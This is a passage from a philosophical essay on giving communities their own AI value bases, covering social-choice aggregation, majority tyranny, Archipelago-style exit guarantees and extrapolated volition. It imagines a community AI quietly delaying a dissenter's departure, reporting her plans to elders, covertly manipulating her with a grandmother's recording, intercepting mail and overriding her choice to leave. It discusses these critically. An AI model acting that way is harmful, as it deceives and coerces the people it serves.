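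Pressure from outside does not always have this effect. Jehovah's Witnesses relaxed their handling of minors' wrongdoing while the Norwegian case was in the courts, though the timing alone does not show that the case caused the change. Parekh advises insisting on certain basic rights and otherwise helping reforms that members have already begun to ask for. New York's first divorce law fits that advice, because Orthodox representatives had requested it. But the advice helps little where reformers are too few or too frightened to ask. In the earlier example, the 10 who were left among 80 might wait a long time for their leaders to request help.

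### When exit helps those who stay

Whether leaders respond to a threat to leave depends a good deal on what they want from their members. A farming community that might lose twenty workers before the harvest has a strong reason to bargain. The theory of religious clubs suggests that a strict church might be content to lose twenty doubters. Leaders may be unable to concede without giving up something they consider sacred, and then even a believable threat will grieve them without changing their decision.

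When members can bargain by threatening to leave, those who stay benefit only if the concession applies to everyone. This is more likely if several people make the demand together and ask for a change in the rule. A community can more easily make an exception for one member who wants to study medicine than for thirty who say they will leave unless girls may stay at school until sixteen. Members also need a way to negotiate before anyone leaves, such as a meeting where they can speak without being punished.

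People who have left can sometimes help too, because they can still speak up. Some of the petitions that former Haredim brought over Israeli schools could have helped boys still in class. Former members can also show others that life outside is possible, provided the two groups are still in contact. If the nineteen-year-old became a doctor and came back every summer for the harvest, younger girls could ask her about life outside, but if the community shunned her, they might hear about her only from people who disapproved.

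## What would a community's own AI value base be, and who would be trapped in it?

A community's own AI could be a chatbot that developers have adapted to its members' views, or a much more powerful system that acts on what the members would want if they were wiser. Developers can already build the chatbot, but nobody knows how to build the powerful system. A dissenter can close a chatbot and open another, but she cannot do that with an AI that runs the farm, the common fund and the school.

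Either kind of AI can serve a community well and one of its members badly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether an AI is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost", rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. An AI may do exactly what its designers intended, in a way outsiders can check, and still favour some of the people it affects over others.

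### Models adapted to a community

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well language models can tell what a particular community prefers. It used 12,149 test items built from 6,919 discussion groups on Reddit, where members vote comments up or down. In a typical item, the model being tested was given a post, about four replies, and a profile of the group that another model had written from the group's popular posts. It had to pick the reply that the group liked best.

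The best of the 17 models was right 40% of the time and the worst 30%, compared with about 25% for guessing. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The models were less accurate for groups with few subscribers, so a community of four thousand that has written little online might get an AI that misunderstands it.

The benchmark does measure disagreement inside a group. In another task, models had to estimate how the group's approval was divided among the replies. Lin and Wei measured the division as entropy, which for four replies runs from 0 bits, when one reply gets all the approval, to 2 bits, when all four are equally popular. The average was 1.54 bits, about the same as a split of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Models did badly at this task, especially with minority views.

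These figures may overstate disagreement, because Lin and Wei chose replies that differed in tone and popularity. They may also understate how much people in a village would disagree, because dissenters are more likely to stay in a village than in a Reddit group. Someone who dislikes a Reddit group can leave it with a click, so most of the people who vote there like it.

Even a model that predicted disagreement perfectly might not help dissenters. It could correctly estimate that 5% of the farming community would let girls study chemistry, and still refuse to teach them. Somebody also has to decide what the AI should do about the minority views it finds.

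Developers often make that decision without noticing. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a score to the comparisons, and the model learns to give high-scoring answers. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this method treats disagreement as error in measuring a single truth. Suppose 80 of 100 members want the AI to refuse chemistry lessons and 20 want it to teach them. The fitted scores reproduce those odds of 4 to 1. Developers then choose how strongly, β, to push the model towards high scores. If the model was equally likely to refuse or teach beforehand, the odds of refusal become 4^β to 1. At β = 1 the AI teaches one time in five, but at β = 3 it teaches one time in 65.

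The AI's answer also depends on how developers prepare the comparisons. Suppose it could refuse the nineteen-year-old, lend her a textbook, or teach her. Of 100 members, 55 rank refusing first, lending second and teaching last, while 45 rank lending first, teaching second and refusing last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual method ranks answers as a Borda count does under idealised conditions. A Borda count gives an answer one point each time a member ranks it above another. Lending gets 145 points, refusing 110 and teaching 45, so she gets the textbook. But many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice. Refusing then wins, because it beats each of the others by 55 to 45.

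### A market in community values

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out a more ambitious plan in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to help people flourish. Since communities disagree about what flourishing is, they want many centres of authority instead of a few companies that decide for everyone.

Companies would supply general models, and other organisations would add a layer of values. A community could form a cooperative to write down its norms and turn them into such a layer. An online forum's council could set how strict its AI is, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Auditors would check whether an AI upheld the values its makers had promised, and new forms of arbitration would deal with conflicts between AIs.

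Laukkonen and colleagues say that the cooperatives will succeed only if groups can "freely fork and exit", meaning copy a shared system, change it and leave. That right belongs to groups, so it resembles secession more than the right the nineteen-year-old needs. They also want individual users to be able to choose their AI's aims, but this does not settle who should prevail when a user and her community disagree. With the homeschooling package, the parent chooses the AI's aims for the child who receives the lessons.

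They contrast their plan with China, where the law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values that the Communist Party sets. A group base combines the members' own values, so an AI built for one nation need not have one. The farming community's AI would also lack a group base if the elders alone wrote its norms.

### Grouping people before or after asking them

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares choosing an AI to a group choosing a restaurant. If the group disagrees strongly, it may be better to split up than to make a minority eat somewhere it dislikes. Developers might likewise build several AIs. They could divide people before collecting feedback, for instance by giving each country an AI trained on its own citizens' judgments, or collect everyone's feedback first and then form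 groups. People who felt badly served by an existing AI might also pool their money to build another.

The order makes a large difference. Suppose the people of two equally large villages rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10. In the first village, half answer 2 and half answer 6. In the second, half answer 4 and half answer 8. We can measure their disagreement by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 5 across both villages and 4 within each village, so 80% of the disagreement is between people in the same village.

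| How developers group people | Average answer in each group | Share of disagreement inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 5 | 100% |
| By village | 4 and 6 | 80% |
| Two groups with similar answers | 3 and 7 | 20% |
| Four groups, one for each answer | 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0% |

Grouping people by their answers removes most of the disagreement, but it splits both villages in half. It also works for only one question at a time, because people who agree about obedience may disagree about worship or money. Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible combinations of answers, which is more than the number of people in the farming community.

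Designers could apply the same idea to extrapolated volitions by forming clusters of people whose better-informed selves would want similar things. The nineteen-year-old might then share an AI with devout people elsewhere who value advanced study, instead of with her neighbours. However, this would be circular in Yudkowsky's version, where the AI models people as they would influence one another while growing up further together. The AI would have to extrapolate people's volitions to decide who belongs in a cluster, but those extrapolations would depend on who else is in it.

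Clusters also overlook that one person can belong to several groups. Lin and Wei trained a small model on their community data and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model given only demographic details. The most accurate predictions combined several of a person's identities. For example, religion mattered more for attitudes to citizenship, and social status for views on the role of government. A value base drawn from the nineteen-year-old's religious community would represent only part of what she cares about.

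### Disagreement inside countries

The invented villages are close to what researchers find in real countries. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's measures of cultural values, which cover acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness and discomfort with uncertainty. About 80% of the variation in these values was within countries and about 20% was between them.

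The exact figure depends on the method. The data points were averages of survey samples, which hide disagreement within each sample. But differences in how and when researchers ran the surveys can look like disagreement within a country. Taras and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's original data in which country explained only 1–7% of the variation in individual answers. All these estimates suggest that giving each country its own AI would leave most disagreement about these values within countries.

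Smaller regions would not necessarily be a better basis for separate AIs. Taras and colleagues point out that people within a small enough region may disagree little, but many such regions will resemble each other, so their borders will separate people with similar values. They suggest that occupations and social classes may group people by shared values better than countries do. Taken literally, this would give nurses a better claim to their own AI than the Portuguese, although nurses, unlike the Portuguese, have no government of their own.

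Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large surveys, two of which covered more than sixty countries each, and found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships with others. Only values about conformity seemed to be shared within countries but not across them.

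This slightly weakens the case for separate bases, because a single AI for humanity would have more common ground than people might expect. But people who share broad values can still disagree about a lot. The elders and the nineteen-year-old could both rank family and honesty highest on a questionnaire and disagree about chemistry.

National surveys also provide little evidence about close communities. Lin and Wei justify building AIs for communities partly by saying that members of a social group tend to have very similar values. That is doubtful for a country but more plausible for four thousand farmers who teach their children the same beliefs and lose some of the doubters in each generation. A group base may therefore suit such a community better than it would a nation. But the few people it does not suit would be more isolated, because they would have hardly any allies.

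### A majority that needs nobody's help

In ordinary politics, an outvoted minority has some protection because it can make trouble. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) considers what would happen if it could not. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly pleasant if a powerful AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Some voting rules always choose an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Hurting the 49% would win every such vote by 51 to 49, so an AI that followed one of these rules would do it, although the majority hardly cares.

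A human majority that only slightly wanted the cruelty would not attempt it, because it might cause a civil war. If a member of the majority values the cruelty at 1 and a war at −100, and thinks the cruelty has a one-in-ten chance of causing a war, she is better off by 9 without it. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk of war, and she would then gain 1 from the cruelty.

Something similar can happen with much less malice. The elders of a farming community without AI need people to teach, keep accounts and bring in the harvest. A sympathetic teacher might lend the nineteen-year-old a chemistry book, and twenty young people who threatened to leave just before the harvest might get the rule on schooling changed. If an AI does the teaching and the harvesting, nobody lends her the book and the elders have much less reason to give in to the threat. She may also find it harder to appeal,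 because the elders can say that the AI has already considered what she would want if she were wiser.

She could also be better off. An AI that extrapolated the members' volitions might find that they would drop the rule on schooling if they knew more. It might also protect her from violence more reliably than a village constable. An AI that acted on the members' present opinions would be less likely to change the rule.

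Cederborg's majority is deliberately extreme, and the example does not count against every way of combining people's wishes. The 49% should easily win under a rule that gives weight to strength of feeling, as Yudkowsky originally proposed.

But someone has to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and Cederborg shows how this can go wrong. One method rescales everyone's preferences so that they vary by the same amount across all the options. Bob, a hypothetical and very unusual person, wants exactly one outcome and thinks all the others are equally worthless. If the AI has a trillion options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite a million points above every other option. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the rest, the gap between a good option and a bad one is only 2 points. Bob could therefore outvote almost 500,000 such people who all disliked his choice, and the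 farming community has only four thousand members.

### A bargain that rewards malice

Another way to protect minorities is to give them something to bargain with. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, a delegate for each person negotiates knowing that if the talks fail, a lottery will make one of the delegates dictator. Cederborg's 51% would give up their plan at once, because otherwise there would be a 49% chance that one of their intended victims would decide everything.

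Unfortunately, the lottery gives the most power to people who want to do the most harm. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Cederborg with this point and gives an example. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, and the other 99% all want the same heaven, the lottery is worth this much to each of them:

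0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% would be slightly better off letting the 1% have all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. If hell were only ten times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.89 to them, and they would give up at most 0.11 to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this problem was reason enough not to start the negotiations from such a lottery.

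In a community of four thousand, 1% is forty people. The nineteen-year-old would gain very little from this arrangement because she does not want to hurt anyone. In the unlikely event that the lottery chose her, she would let girls stay at school longer. Most of her neighbours could live with that, so they would not offer her much to prevent it.

The obvious fixes also have problems. Designers could let delegates propose only actions that make nobody worse off, but Cederborg argues that in a very large group every action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. They could instead drop the lottery, but then a solid majority could again do what it likes. Cederborg thinks the problem is the idea of an AI that does what a group wants.

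Nobody knows whether people's extrapolated volitions would include wishes like these, so the examples cannot show how likely such a disaster is. They show that a rule can look fair to minorities and still fail them badly. A community might not get a second chance with a powerful AI, whereas voters can try to repair a bad electoral system at the next election.

### Which limits still apply without territory?

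Harry Beran argued that territories should be allowed to vote on secession because neighbours cannot easily live under different states. But neighbours, and even people in the same house, can use AIs with different value bases. In the earlier example, no further vote could free the 400 scattered opponents of secession, but they could all share a value base without moving.

A second AI helps only with things people can do separately. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the US federal government might want one AI system for decisions that affect all its citizens, and that adopting two would be "tantamount to splitting the country in two". In the farming community, a second AI could teach the nineteen-year-old chemistry without using anyone's land. But the money for college would come from a shared fund, and two AIs cannot both decide what to plant in the same field. When an AI controls shared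 land or money, a new value base raises most of the same problems as a new state.

Most practical limits on secession are much weaker for AI value bases than for states. A value base doesn't need hospitals or an army, so requiring it to be able to function would exclude very few groups. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, costs limit the number of countries. If each additional unit cost a hundredth as much, the efficient number would rise from 10 to 100. Laukkonen and colleagues describe small community models that developers can attach to a general model without retraining it, so adding a value base might cost little. The poor results for small groups in CommunityBench suggest a different minimum size, based on how much data a group has produced. That minimum will fall if AIs learn to understand people from less data.

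Leaving can also be too easy. Anna, Ben and Carla kept changing partners until moving became difficult enough to stop them. If people could change value bases without any difficulty, some groups might never settle.

Limits based on nationhood or a shared political history also become much weaker. David Miller's case for nations rested on their members' special duties to one another, and people who use the same chemistry tutor have no such duties. Existing borders could still separate one country's AI from another's, but clusters based on people's answers have no inherited borders.

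The remedial theory of secession still partly applies to AI value bases. Someone who suffers serious injustice under a group base has a claim to leave it, whether or not the base has any territory. It is harder to justify making a person without a grievance stay. If a grievance is required only when a secession is dangerous, that person may leave, because switching to another chatbot endangers nobody.

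A hundred people in a warehouse, who are otherwise no threat to their neighbours, might become one if they had a very powerful AI. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AIs with different goals may come into conflict, and they think it might be best to avoid having competing AIs at all. This danger gives outsiders a principled reason to limit what any AI may do to people outside its value base, much as Anna Stilz denied self-government to groups whose aims conflict with basic justice. The limit would apply equally to AIs serving one person or a million, so it would not stop communities from splitting. But it would require some authority over all the AIs, so their communities could not be fully independent of one another.

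## What would a guarantee of real exit contain, and whose choice would trigger it?

An authority that stopped powerful AIs from harming people outside their value bases could also ensure that members can leave. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined such an authority for ordinary communities in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). His world has no AIs, but it contains most of what a guarantee of exit from group bases would need.

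### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander was trying to solve a problem in liberalism. A government that may stop only violence and theft can do nothing about tobacco advertising, which harms people by changing what seems normal. If the government may also stop indirect harms, every group can claim that another group's way of life damages society. These arguments rarely end, so the stronger group tends to get its way.

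His solution is to let people separate. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. Conservative Christians settle one island and lesbian separatists another. Most islands have a charter that newcomers must accept. A central government called UniGov stops the communities from invading or polluting one another, and from broadcasting to those that don't want to listen.

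UniGov's most important work concerns children. Alexander imagines Christian settlers whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and be on another island the next day. A younger child may not know that she can leave, or may think that leaving would betray her family. UniGov therefore regulates child-rearing and sends every island a teacher, who goes through a list of other communities and explains how to reach a UniGov representative. The list begins with a neutral capital that admits everyone and ends with a reminder that anyone with enough supporters can have a ship and an empty island.

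Alexander describes this as taking liberalism "one meta-level up", because it lets communities live by their own values as a liberal state lets individuals live by theirs. But he doubts that it is practical, because the real world has no empty archipelago and people make little use of the exits they already have. Many Americans say they prefer the policies of Canada, a neighboring country with the same language, but hardly any move there. Property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are, and a free ticket doesn't replace them.

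*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the islands would keep splitting until most had one or two inhabitants. It argues that even strict people dislike having rules applied to themselves, so anyone facing punishment would start a new island. It also predicts that people would put up with oppressive islands that produced the goods they needed. These predictions conflict, though each could be true of different people. If AIs did the farming and manufacturing, fewer people would have to stay for the goods, and the islands would be more likely to break up.

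Commenters replied that Alexander's model was for judging real changes and need not work as a blueprint. That is a fair defence of the islands but a weaker one of UniGov, because Alexander leaves nearly every difficult case for UniGov to solve.

### What a person would need in order to leave an AI's value base

William Galston's conditions for a meaningful right of exit concern the state of the person who might leave. A member of a group base has a further difficulty, because the AI she wants to leave may run the school, the mail, the bus and the common fund.

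She must first know that other value bases exist and roughly how people live under them. Otherwise she may stay in a life she hates because she has never heard of another. A weekly class like UniGov's would help less than it seems. One hour a week for 36 weeks a year, from age five to fourteen, comes to 324 hours. If the community's AI taught her for five hours a day on 180 days a year, it would have 8,100 hours, 25 times as many, and could use some of them to teach her to distrust the visiting teacher. A rule that the AI must answer honestly might do more good than a longer class. The AI could still teach that women elsewhere are wrong to become doctors, but if a girl asked whether they do, it would have to say yes.

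She also needs a way to ask for help that the community's AI can neither block nor read. Alexander's embassy is a building a girl can walk to. In the farming community, the nineteen-year-old would probably have to ask the AI to book her a bus seat. An AI that served the members' combined values might find reasons to delay her even if no elder had told it to. It might also tell the elders her plans before she was ready.

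In Alexander's proposal, if a community obstructs exit, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". He is presumably joking, but he proposes nothing milder. Collective punishment would ruin the nineteen-year-old's sister along with the elders. An enforcer could more sensibly punish the people responsible and take control of the mail and the bus away from the community's AI.

The right to leave any community is worth little if no other community has to admit the person leaving. In *Book Review* (2017), a discussion of a book on unusual legal systems, Alexander describes how Amish congregations deal with people who move to escape punishment. If one congregation accepts someone whom another is shunning, the second shuns everyone in the first. Members can therefore switch congregations easily only while they are in good standing. Communities with AIs could make the same agreement, and it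 would keep out a woman whose only offence was studying chemistry just as it would keep out a thief. At least one value base must therefore accept everyone, as Alexander's capital does. It must also be a decent place to live, because leaders have little to fear from members whose only alternative is miserable.

She will need something to live on, and her community may owe her money. Alexander worries about the opposite problem, in which young people take an expensive education from a high-tax island and then move away to avoid paying for anyone else's. He would charge them extra tax, possibly payable to UniGov so that the lesbian separatist does not have to support the island that oppressed her. But some people who leave have already contributed more than they received. Suppose the farming community spent $40,000 on the nineteen-year-old's schooling, and her five years of work since then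 were worth $15,000 a year more than her keep. She has contributed $75,000, so the community owes her $35,000. A surgeon who left the day after finishing $200,000 of training would owe money instead. In that case the enforcer should collect it from later earnings, because a debt that people must settle before they go can stop them from leaving, as it stopped the poorer subjects of the princes at Augsburg.

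Her records matter too. An AI that has taught her for nine years has a record of what she understands and how she learns. If she cannot take that record with her, her next AI will start from nothing and a college will have no evidence of her ability.

The community's AI could also use its information about her to change her mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A designer who checks only whether an AI satisfies people's stated preferences therefore cannot tell whether the AI shaped those preferences. The AI would pass this check if it talked the nineteen-year-old out of medicine and then helped her become a contented farmer.

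A guarantee could hardly forbid all influence on the nineteen-year-old, since her mother will want a say, but it could forbid covert influence. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) calls an influence covert if it can explain what a person wants only while it remains hidden from her. One of his examples, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice. The customers think they just fancy some ice cream. If they learned about the advertisements, they might still want it, but they would need a different reason. By this test, an elder may tell the nineteen-year-old that her grandmother would miss her, but the community's AI may not wait until it detects that she is lonely and then play a recording of her grandmother singing, if this works only because she does not know why she is hearing it.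 The same rule should apply to AIs outside the community that try to recruit her.

Finally, an AI could make shunning much harder to evade. When people enforce it, a sister can still write in secret to someone who has left. An AI that handled all the mail could stop her letter and refuse her next loan for trying to send it. The guarantee could forbid both while leaving every relative free not to write. The nineteen-year-old's mother might still not write to her, but that would be the mother's own decision.

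### Who would enforce the guarantee?

The critical LessWrong post asks who would control UniGov's army, who its teachers would be, and who would decide what they taught. It also objects that the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Alexander answers that they would be proud to belong to the Archipelago, and admits that this is part of his fantasy.

One defence is to keep the enforcer's mandate as narrow as possible. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, an essay partly about the Archipelago, compares UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that if activists used the agency to promote gay rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility there and Iran would get the bomb. Similarly, strict communities might trust an enforcer that protected only the right to leave.

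This is good advice, but it does not describe UniGov very well, since Alexander also makes UniGov responsible for war, pollution, broadcasting, child-rearing and some taxes. A mandate to protect exit is also harder to keep narrow than a mandate to inspect nuclear sites, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, but somebody has to judge whether a father's warning was a threat. The agency also has no army, and the essay concedes that powerful countries can ignore it.

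To detect covert persuasion by a community's AI, an enforcer would probably need an AI at least as capable. That AI would have power over all the others, and it would need its own values to decide what counted as coercion or an honest answer. The designers would therefore have to choose one set of values for everyone on at least these questions, which is partly what they had divided humanity into separate value bases to avoid.

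Community leaders would be a poor value base for the enforcer. Each of them could lose members, so together they would have little interest in making exit easy. A base of every individual in every community would at least include the people who might want to leave. But if most people belonged to strict communities and supported their rules, they might want a weak guarantee.

Arbital gives a reason for some optimism. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to settle the matter by experiment, and people who disagree about values might similarly agree on a procedure, especially before they know the result. Communities could accept a rule about exit in the same way. Christians would want a convert on an atheist island to be able to leave, and the atheists would want the same for a doubter among the Christians. The rule is less attractive to the farmers, who can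 guess the result in advance because they lose a few of their young people in each generation and attract almost nobody.

### Does the guarantee impose liberalism?

If a community believes that a vow made at baptism binds a person for life, a rule that lets each adult decide whether to stay settles the main question against it. Other principles proposed as a common framework for AI face the same difficulty. In the Cosmos Institute's *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age?*, a reader named Turner Halle objected that not everyone shares the institute's principles of truth-seeking, autonomy and decentralisation. The reply accepted that these are substantive commitments. Alexander concedes much the same about the Archipelago when he talks of liberalism at a higher level.

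*Position* (2026), a paper on which human values AI should follow, defends a minimum standard for all AIs as "not an imposition of alien standards". It argues that people who think about which AI they would want to deal with choose an accurate and competent one over one that flatters them. The argument is plausible for honesty, since even a strict elder does not want an AI that lies to him. It is much less plausible for exit, because he may have thought about vows for forty years and concluded that people should keep them. Telling him that deep down he wanted to let members go would treat him the way he treats the nineteen-year-old when he says a wiser version of her would accept the rule on schooling.

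A better reply from supporters of the guarantee is that any division of authority needs some common rule. Suppose the nineteen-year-old moves to another community and the elders demand her return. An outside authority can protect her, send her back, or let the two communities fight over her. Sending her back would also impose values, and would require force against someone who has harmed nobody.

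That reply shows that a rule is needed, but not which one. The case for exit also differs between parts of the guarantee. Kukathas, who relies on conscience rather than autonomy, would agree that nobody may drag her home. He would probably object to a compulsory class about other ways of life, and most strict communities would accept an embassy more readily than a teacher. A guarantee that included both the embassy and the class would be a liberal institution, and its supporters would do better to defend it as one than to call it neutral.

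### Present choice and idealised choice

The enforcer also has to know when someone has chosen to leave. The simplest rule is to take an adult at her word. But an AI that served extrapolated volitions would decide nearly everything else by what people would choose on reflection, and its designers might want to decide membership the same way. A person who now asks to leave might on reflection choose to stay, or the reverse.

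| | She would stay on reflection | She would leave on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to stay now | She stays | Should anyone encourage her to leave, or move her? |
| She wants to leave now | Should anyone delay her, or stop her? | She leaves |

Philosophers have long used idealised choices to explain what is good for a person, in what they call full-information accounts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and connects it to Yudkowsky's proposal. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, which may differ from what the informed version would want for herself. A nineteen-year-old who knew everything would already know chemistry and not want lessons for herself, but she might well want her actual self to have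 them.

The post sets out four objections by the philosopher David Sobel. A person's outlook changes, so she has many informed selves, who may disagree. At twenty she might advise herself to study medicine, and at fifty to stay on the farm. She may also be unable to judge some lives without living them, and living one can spoil her judgement of another. Sobel considers an informed self who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. He objects that she might then be unable to judge the lives fairly, and that the experience might drive her mad. She might also find her actual life so limited by comparison that she thought her actual self would be better off dead.

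Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. To appreciate both a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute insensitivity, an adviser would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left to prefer either. Rosati adds that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Norlin thinks the first argument shows a difficulty but doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible. He suggests counting only the information the person herself could take in. For the nineteen-year-old's sister, who has never wanted to do anything but farm, this would mean asking what she would think after a few more years of school and some time in a city.

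crazy88 and the co-author reply to Sobel that an AI does not need a definition of a person's good, only a reasonable estimate. It could simulate versions of her who had developed in different ways and let them vote and bargain. This gives the conflicting voices a way to reach a decision, and nobody has to live through every life. As the post concedes, though, someone must decide which versions get a vote.

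That decision can determine the result. Suppose that 80% of the sister's simulated selves would choose to leave after a year in a city, compared with 30% of those who spent the year studying the faith. If each group has 50 of the 100 votes, 55 favour leaving. If the city group has 20 votes and the faith group has 80, only 40 do. Two honest designers could therefore get opposite answers about the same woman. The community's own AI would probably lean towards staying, since it would extrapolate her among her neighbours. Such an estimate may be good enough for advice, but it is a weak basis for moving someone out of her home.

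### When she wants to stay but would leave on reflection

The sister says she is happy on the farm. She may be right, or she may have stopped wanting other things because she could not have them. The philosopher Jon Elster called the second case an adaptive preference and illustrated it with Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Colburn argues that the fox's preference is flawed because its real explanation is covert. The fox thinks he dislikes the grapes because of their taste, and he could not keep thinking so if he saw that he dislikes them because they are out of reach.

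Colburn contrasts this with what Elster called character planning, in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately learns to want what she can have. If the sister decided at fourteen that college is only for proud people, without noticing that she did so just after learning she could never go, her preference is like the fox's. If she knew that college was closed to her and set out to become good at farming and to enjoy it, she chose her preference for herself. A visitor would see a contented farmer in both cases.

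Extrapolation would not necessarily correct an adaptive preference. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who does not want to wash the dishes but, because of her upbringing, wishes she had only obedient desires. Under Yudkowsky's formula, an AI would work out what people would want if they were closer to the people they would like to be. This might remove the wife's reluctance and leave her wish to be obedient in place. Colburn suggests that this wish may itself be an adaptation to a society with few places for independent women. An AI would therefore have to decide which of her wishes to distrust before it could extrapolate any of them.

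Being more suspicious of people's actual desires is also dangerous. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes how some theorists respond to adaptation by setting stricter conditions on which desires count towards a person's well-being. This strengthens the worry that policymakers who followed them would override what people want. If an enforcer removed contented women from their homes because their better selves would have left, many people would fear it more than they fear the elders. Adaptation also happens outside strict communities. A city student who could never have joined the farmers may find it convenient to think that the farmers' life is dull.

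A paid year away, with her place in the community kept open, would test whether the sister really wants to stay. A prediction that she would leave on reflection could be a reason to offer her that year, and perhaps to offer it again when she is twenty-five, but it should not oblige her to accept. A year in a city does change people, and the elders may object to that, but she would know that she was there and why, so the city's influence would be no more covert than theirs.

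The AI should give its prediction only to her, and only if she asks. Arbital warns that people who inspect an extrapolation's result will be tempted to override it. Ancient Greeks, for example, might have overridden a result that included too few glorious deaths in battle. Elders who could see the predictions would have a list of the members most likely to leave, including some who had not yet considered leaving.

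### When she wants to leave but would stay on reflection

The opposite mismatch gives the elders a reason to stop her. Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative freedom, which is roughly which doors are open to a person, from positive freedom, which is roughly whether she is in control of her own life. Berlin pointed out that rulers have used the positive idea to repress people. They claim to speak for a person's true or rational self, and can then describe forcing her as setting her free. An AI that kept the nineteen-year-old in the valley because her wiser self would want to stay would be doing the same thing, even though it would have better evidence than those rulers had.

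Even with very good evidence, an AI that stopped people from leaving whenever it predicted they would stay on reflection would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people ask to leave various communities, that 100 of them would stay on reflection, and that the AI predicts correctly 95% of the time in both groups. It would stop 95 of the 100, but also 45 of the 900 who would still want to leave. Nearly a third of the 140 people it stopped would have been stopped by mistake.

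These mistakes would also be hard to discover. Someone the AI stopped from leaving cannot show that she would have been glad to go, and after twenty years she may have adapted so well that she is grateful to the elders. By contrast, a person who leaves and regrets it can say so, and can come home if her community will take her back.

Her present choice should decide for a more basic reason. Members need a right to leave partly because the AI may have misunderstood them or given their values too little weight. If the AI's estimate of what they want could cancel that right, the right would not protect them when the estimate was wrong. The AI may therefore extrapolate its members' wishes about crops and loans, but it still has to take them at their word about leaving.

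The enforcer need not act on every impulse. If the nineteen-year-old is leaving because she wrongly believes a college has accepted her, someone should tell her it hasn't. She should be able to talk to an adviser whom neither community employs. A delay of a few days would protect people who are ill, frightened or covertly persuaded by an outside AI, but it needs a fixed limit. If she has heard the facts and still wants to go, nobody should ask her to prove her reasons are good.

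### Children

A present choice cannot play the same role for a six-year-old, who may want to leave home because of a bath and forget about it by the next day. Her idealised choice is no more useful, because an informed adult version of her must have grown up somewhere and will probably endorse the way of life she grew up with, whether among the farmers or in the capital. Rosati's doubt about a neutral standpoint is strongest here, because the child does not yet have settled values to extrapolate from.

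Arbital includes very young children in humanity's value base partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes, and partly because it would be unfair to ignore people because they have no power. Those are good reasons to count children's interests, but an AI can't infer from them which upbringing a child would choose.

Adults must therefore decide for her, and the guarantee can limit what they decide. If someone is hurting her, an outside court should be able to remove her whether or not she asks. Otherwise the aim should be to let her choose later, which requires basic schooling and an AI tutor that does not lie to her about the outside world. She should also be able to speak privately with an outsider at any age. UniGov's representatives accept children's requests to leave, but Alexander does not say how old a child must be. A guarantee could let a sixteen-year-old move to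 a guardian elsewhere after a hearing and give her the full right to leave at eighteen. These ages are somewhat arbitrary, as are those for voting and marriage.

Children also move when their parents do. If a couple leaves the farming community with a ten-year-old who loves it, she loses her friends, her school and perhaps her faith because her parents used their right to leave. Parents everywhere make such decisions, and a community that has always let parents decide how to raise their children has little ground to object. If one parent leaves and the other stays, both have the same claim, and a family court outside the community will have to decide where the child lives and which AI teaches her.

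## Does guaranteed exit reduce a group base to individual bases?

If the guarantee of exit works, the farming community's AI can refuse to teach the nineteen-year-old chemistry only while she stays. Every other rule likewise applies to members only while they stay. According to the reduction claim, such an AI therefore serves four thousand separate people who are currently content with the same arrangement. If the claim is true, elders who accept the guarantee in the hope of keeping some authority are making a mistake, and designers who want to protect dissenters might as well give everyone an individual base from the start.

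### Dave and his knuckles

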